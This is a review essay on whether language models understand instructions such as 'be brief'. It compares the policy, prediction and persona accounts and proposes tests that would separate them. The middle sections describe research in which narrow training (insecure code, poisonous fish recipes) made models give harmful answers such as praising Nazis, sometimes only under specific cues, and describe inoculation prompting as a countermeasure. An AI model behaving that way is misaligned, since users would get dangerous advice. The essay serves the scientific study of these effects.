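In the earlier example, training multiplied the odds of a short answer by 7.4 and raised its probability to 45%. Someone who favours the policy account will say that the model chooses the short answer more often because training rewarded it. Someone who favours the prediction account will say that training gave the model evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.4 to 1, that the Assistant writes short answers. Both accounts give 45%, so no measurement of the answers to that prompt could distinguish between them.

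The other accounts also overlap. A network may complete patterns by representing what the user asked for, and it would probably need such a representation to simulate a character who complies. Bender and colleagues make a claim about meaning, and finding a useful internal signal doesn't refute it. The accounts differ substantively on what happens when the wording is misleading, the behaviour is new, or researchers interfere with the network.

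### Misleading and missing instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models learn a task faster when the prompt describes it properly. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A proper prompt asked whether the first sentence justifies saying the second. A misleading one asked whether the text was sports news, and an irrelevant one put a remark about overboiling fish stock between the two sentences.

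After learning from a few labelled examples, models did as well with the irrelevant prompts as with the proper ones. This held for models from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Misleading prompts hurt performance more, but not consistently.

Without examples, only T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, did significantly better with proper prompts than with every other kind. Even so, it scored 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper prompt. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that correctly answered that question would have scored 52.7%.

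The models were far more sensitive to the words they had to answer with. ALBERT, the smallest model, scored 22 points lower after 32 examples when "no" meant that one sentence followed from another and "yes" meant that it didn't. This drop suggests that the model doesn't ignore what words usually mean.

In most of these experiments, the instruction was also redundant. The labelled examples showed what to do, and even without them, few tasks plausibly fit two sentences followed by a yes-or-no answer. "Be brief" is different because usually nothing else in the context indicates that the answer should be short. A model would fail in a comparable way if it shortened its answers just as much when told to be thorough. Current models don't fail this way with word limits, at least, since a limit of 1,000 words makes their answers longer.

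Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed most of the instructions during training as well. They tuned a model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of tasks. They cut the definition of each classification task to the list of allowed labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. The model did almost as well on new tasks as one trained and tested with full definitions.

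A baseline that picked one of the allowed labels at random got 42.6% of classification answers right. The tuned model got 43% after training on one example per task, up from about 13% before tuning. Nearly all of that gain could have come from learning to answer in an allowed format, which the model did 27% of the time before tuning and 97% afterwards. With 200 examples per task it reached 52%, so it eventually learned more than the format.

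However, the stripped prompts still contained two worked examples, which could reveal the task. Kung and Peng also got a different result when they removed definitions from the prompts given to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on a wide variety of user requests. Its score fell only from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification tasks, but from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that required writing text. The definition mattered most in the writing tasks, where a list of labels couldn't replace it, and a request for brevity belongs with those tasks.

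Models may also learn to use instructions during pretraining rather than instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues found that base models already rank the right response to an instruction above another response, so a model tuned on data without instructions could still use them later. Kung and Peng acknowledge that pretraining may provide some understanding of instructions, but they didn't test this.

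### Do the older results hold for current models?

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, revisited the question with four newer open models. They had a language model write system prompts that did not mention the task, discarded any that contained forbidden words, tested the rest and rewrote the best ones over several rounds. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B reached 73.2% accuracy with the best of these prompts, 68.0% with a method that tailors the prompt to each benchmark, and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt, which contained instructions on how to approach problems.

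This looks like a stronger form of Webson and Pavlick's result, but the benchmark question already specified the task, so the system prompt didn't need to. The search also picked the best of up to 96 candidates for each benchmark. The result shows that some unrelated prompts help, but not that the content of a typical instruction makes no difference.

The researchers' other experiment is closer to a request for brevity, because the model could learn what was wanted only from the prompt. They tried to make models answer school maths problems with an even number, a prime number or a number below 10, whatever the correct answer was. The table shows the percentage of answers that were of the desired kind, for a direct command and for the best unrelated prompt.

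| Model | Even, command | Even, unrelated | Prime, command | Prime, unrelated | Below 10, command | Below 10, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.8 | 75.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 21.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.5 | 68.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 77.9 | 72.6 | 16.9 | 14.8 | 40.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.5 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 15.4 | 78.0 | 18.3 |

The two smallest models did no better with the command than with unrelated text. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime number about four times as often when told to. It may have written "7" every time, but even that requires connecting the word "prime" with a suitable number. Batorski and colleagues describe the large model's results on these tasks as mixed because their unrelated prompts did badly, but these results are the study's best evidence that models use an instruction's content.

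A few of the unrelated prompts also had relevant meanings. The researchers searched among prompts about coming first for ones that would make models choose option A in multiple-choice tests. On one benchmark, the best of these made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct command. The prompt's meaning mattered for this task, because mostly gibberish prompts led the model to choose A only 56.7% of the time, although they raised accuracy as much as readable prompts did.

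The older finding still partly holds. Irrelevant wording still affects current models, and small changes in how a word count is phrased still make even leading commercial models miss it often. But the claim that a model does equally well whatever the instruction says doesn't match how large models now behave when the instruction is their only source of information.

A prompt's tone can affect the length of a response even when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular length. Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes two studies by Penn State researchers. In the July 2026 study, they gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones. Rude, threatening prompts that expressed urgency got shorter responses, while polite and flattering ones got longer responses. Response length varied by up to 44.3%, and accuracy changed much less. In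 the 2025 study, which used only 50 questions, GPT-4o got 84.8% of answers right with very rude prompts, four points more than with very polite ones.

That effect is comparable in size to the effect of "Be concise" in some small models. It counts against the idea that a model shortens its answer only when it has identified a request to do so. But the effect needn't be shallow, since people also tend to answer an impatient stranger in fewer words, and an urgent message is a fairly good sign that the sender wants a quick reply. Pattern completion and simulation of a character both predict shorter answers to such messages. The tested models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the latest, and newer ones may respond less to tone.

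### Learning a behaviour from a description

Models that act on a description without seeing any examples are the clearest difficulty for simple pattern completion. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit, such as Pangolin, which answered in German. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, then gave it a question in English and told it to reply as one of them. The training text contained no reply by Pangolin, and the test prompt didn't mention German.

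When the researchers repeated one description 300 times, the model's average score over the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise. When they instead used 300 different wordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%, which is clearly above the baseline, though the model still usually failed. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for their account and report only that the model answers in German.

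In a harder version, the prompt named the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. The best average score was 9%. However, some GPT-3 models answered most questions in German with one wording of the prompt, even though that wording contained neither "Pangolin" nor "German".

In a further experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a small LLaMA model for positive film reviews, with a reward ten times larger for writing in German. Models that had trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot, soon found the larger reward and wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models trained without those descriptions never found it, so the descriptions had changed which behaviour the models tried.

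Berglund and colleagues point out that these models had seen plenty of German in pretraining. A defender of pattern completion could argue that training linked "Pangolin" to "German", and "German" to German words, without any understanding of what a chatbot is. That explanation seems possible for a language, but it would be much less plausible for a habit that appears in no existing text. The researchers suggest using such a habit as a tougher test.

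The persona selection model explains the result more directly. According to the model, a statement about the Assistant is evidence about its character, just as a sample reply is. If so, training on many documents that describe the Assistant as concise should shorten its answers, even if those documents contain no short answers to imitate.

### A request can change what a model learns from a reply

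If a model treats replies as evidence about a character, the same reply should teach it different things depending on whether someone asked for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models to give insecure code to users who had asked for ordinary code. The models then misbehaved far outside programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The original tests found no such effect in models trained on data where the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

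Bayes' rule shows how the request could make the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a helpful Assistant against a malicious one are 99 to 1, and that a helpful character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One reply with unrequested insecure code cuts the odds to about 2 to 1. If the user requests the insecure code, and both characters would then write it 90% of the time, the odds stay at 99 to 1.

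Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches a model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once that line was removed, but often still in capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish in the training answers, so the model didn't learn to use Spanish by default.

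The content of the added line mattered. For insecure code, a line saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but a very similar line saying only that users often ask for code did not. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A line that relied on this invented fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. These results would be unlikely if the line worked only as a cue tied to its surface wording.

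Tan and colleagues explain the effect without referring to a character. Training changes the model's weights less when the model already gives the reply a high probability. For a token with probability p, the loss −log p changes with the token's score at a rate of p − 1. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the size of that rate falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the training signal on that score is about a twentieth as strong. This explanation is compatible with the persona selection model, under which the instruction makes Spanish more probable because the Assistant does as it is told. The experiments therefore show that instructions affect what a model learns, but not whether a character is the reason.

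By the same reasoning, a model trained on short answers should be less brief by default if each training prompt asked for brevity than if none did. Without the request, the model should learn that the Assistant is naturally brief.

Later work found limits to inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on the educational version of the insecure code, did misbehave broadly when the test prompt resembled the training prompts, for instance by mentioning an educational purpose. After training with inoculation prompts, even a system prompt with the opposite meaning could bring the misbehaviour back if it had a similar form. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an invented word that marked the unwanted behaviour in training. Prompts that negated the inoculation often still triggered the behaviour, though the strength of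 the effect varied widely between training runs.

A model that responds to a negated prompt as if it were the original is following a cue, as the sceptical account predicts. But even when the response is wrong, how the network represents the prompt matters more than the prompt's wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their hidden states were closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did.

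The character account also has to allow for sudden changes of character. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. The researchers suggest that models learn "conditional personas". If every cue could bring its own persona, the character account would be nearly the same as the claim that the model has learned conditional behaviour.

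### Does the character explain everything?

Marks and colleagues describe a test that separates a trained assistant from a pure predictor of text. The prompt is a user's message that offers two tasks, to be chosen by a coin flip: a harmless probability question and a plan to poison a city's water. The model has to continue the message, which breaks off just before the result of the flip.

Across 50 versions of the prompt, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the two results of a fair coin flip about equal probability. After training as an assistant, the model favoured whichever result led to the harmless task. In one example, it wrote that result 88% of the time and the other 1%. The result was part of the user's text, so a model that predicted only the Assistant's words would not be expected to show this bias.

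This supports the policy account, but traits of the Assistant may instead have carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues consider both explanations and don't choose between them. They also describe a case that counts against the policy account. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat layout, it continued the line as part of a computer file, so the trained model still behaved much like a predictor of documents outside a conversation. "Be brief" is worth testing in the same way, since a model might continue the text around the request without following it.

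Evidence from models' internal features is similarly mixed. Most features of a tuned model also exist in its base model, and Marks and colleagues cite one comparison in which under 1% were specific to the tuned version. Those few often relate to refusals or to the layout of a conversation. Reinforcement learning has therefore added something new, but less than one would expect if it had turned the predictor into a different kind of system. More reinforcement learning could change that.

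### Understanding and intention

None of these experiments measures understanding directly. Webson and Pavlick note that a person can understand an instruction perfectly and still fail to follow it, because the task is too hard or they choose not to. Someone could also follow an instruction without understanding it, for example by matching the shapes on a label to find the right button in a foreign control room.

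In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. If the rules are good enough, people outside will think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. The person inside doesn't understand the messages, so Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. The rulebook could include a rule to send fewer characters whenever the symbols for "be brief" arrive, and the person would follow it without knowing what the symbols meant. Searle's critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese.

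Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. By that standard, a model that shortens its answers when asked in many wordings and languages, but keeps the one warning that matters, would understand "be brief" in the ordinary sense. Failures would also count, so a model that treats "don't be brief" as "be brief" would understand less. Marks and colleagues hold a partly similar view. They think it is risky to attribute goals and beliefs to a language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one does with a character in a novel.

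The answer depends on whether the right behaviour and internal organisation are enough for a model to count as following an instruction. Searle would say they are not, however well the model did, while Dennett would say nothing more is needed. More data on answer lengths won't settle that disagreement.

A comparison with people doesn't settle the question either. In *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) hypothesises that evolution gave humans a bias towards acting on spoken instructions, much as instruction tuning does for a model. If so, people's ability to follow instructions also has a kind of training history, so such a history can't by itself rule out understanding.

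Intention is easier to study by experiment. Someone who intends to write 50 words will shorten the rest if the opening runs long. In this limited sense, an intention is an aim that stays fixed while the means change, and a model could have one whether or not it understands anything in Searle's sense.

### Tests that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test whether a model aims for a particular length by writing the opening of its answer themselves. Suppose a user asks for 50 words and the researchers supply the first 10 or the first 30. A model that steers towards the target should add about 40 words after the shorter opening and 20 after the longer one. With "be brief", a model that only infers what kind of writer it is imitating might instead add more words after the longer opening, because a long opening is evidence of a wordy writer. Both openings would have to convey the same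 information, or the longer one might leave less to say.

New combinations of constraints would test how far a model depends on familiar patterns. Suppose a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. If it handles them independently, it should meet both 72% of the time. A result near 72% for a pair that nobody is likely to have requested before would count against simple pattern completion, and a result of 30% would favour it. Some constraints are harder to meet together, so researchers would need to compare the new pair with a common pair that people find equally hard. They would also need constraints that developers haven't trained on, which rules out much of IFEval.

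*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on requests for things that training normally discourages, such as three deliberate typos, code without comments or a wrong answer. If a model falls back on its usual behaviour, the cause could be either familiar patterns or past rewards. Comparing the base, instruction-tuned and final models would help to tell which, because only the final model has learned from rewards.

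Researchers can test the internal account as proposed earlier, by subtracting the vector for brevity while "be brief" stays in the prompt. If the account is correct, the answers should return to their normal length, but the model should still follow other instructions in the same prompt, such as a request to write in French.

An experiment like the one with Pangolin could test the character account on a habit that no text demonstrates. Researchers could train a model on documents that describe an invented assistant whose replies are each exactly half as long as the one before, but that include no sample conversations, and then talk to the model for several turns. If it gave replies of 80, 40 and 20 words, a link between the assistant's name and a familiar style wouldn't explain the pattern.
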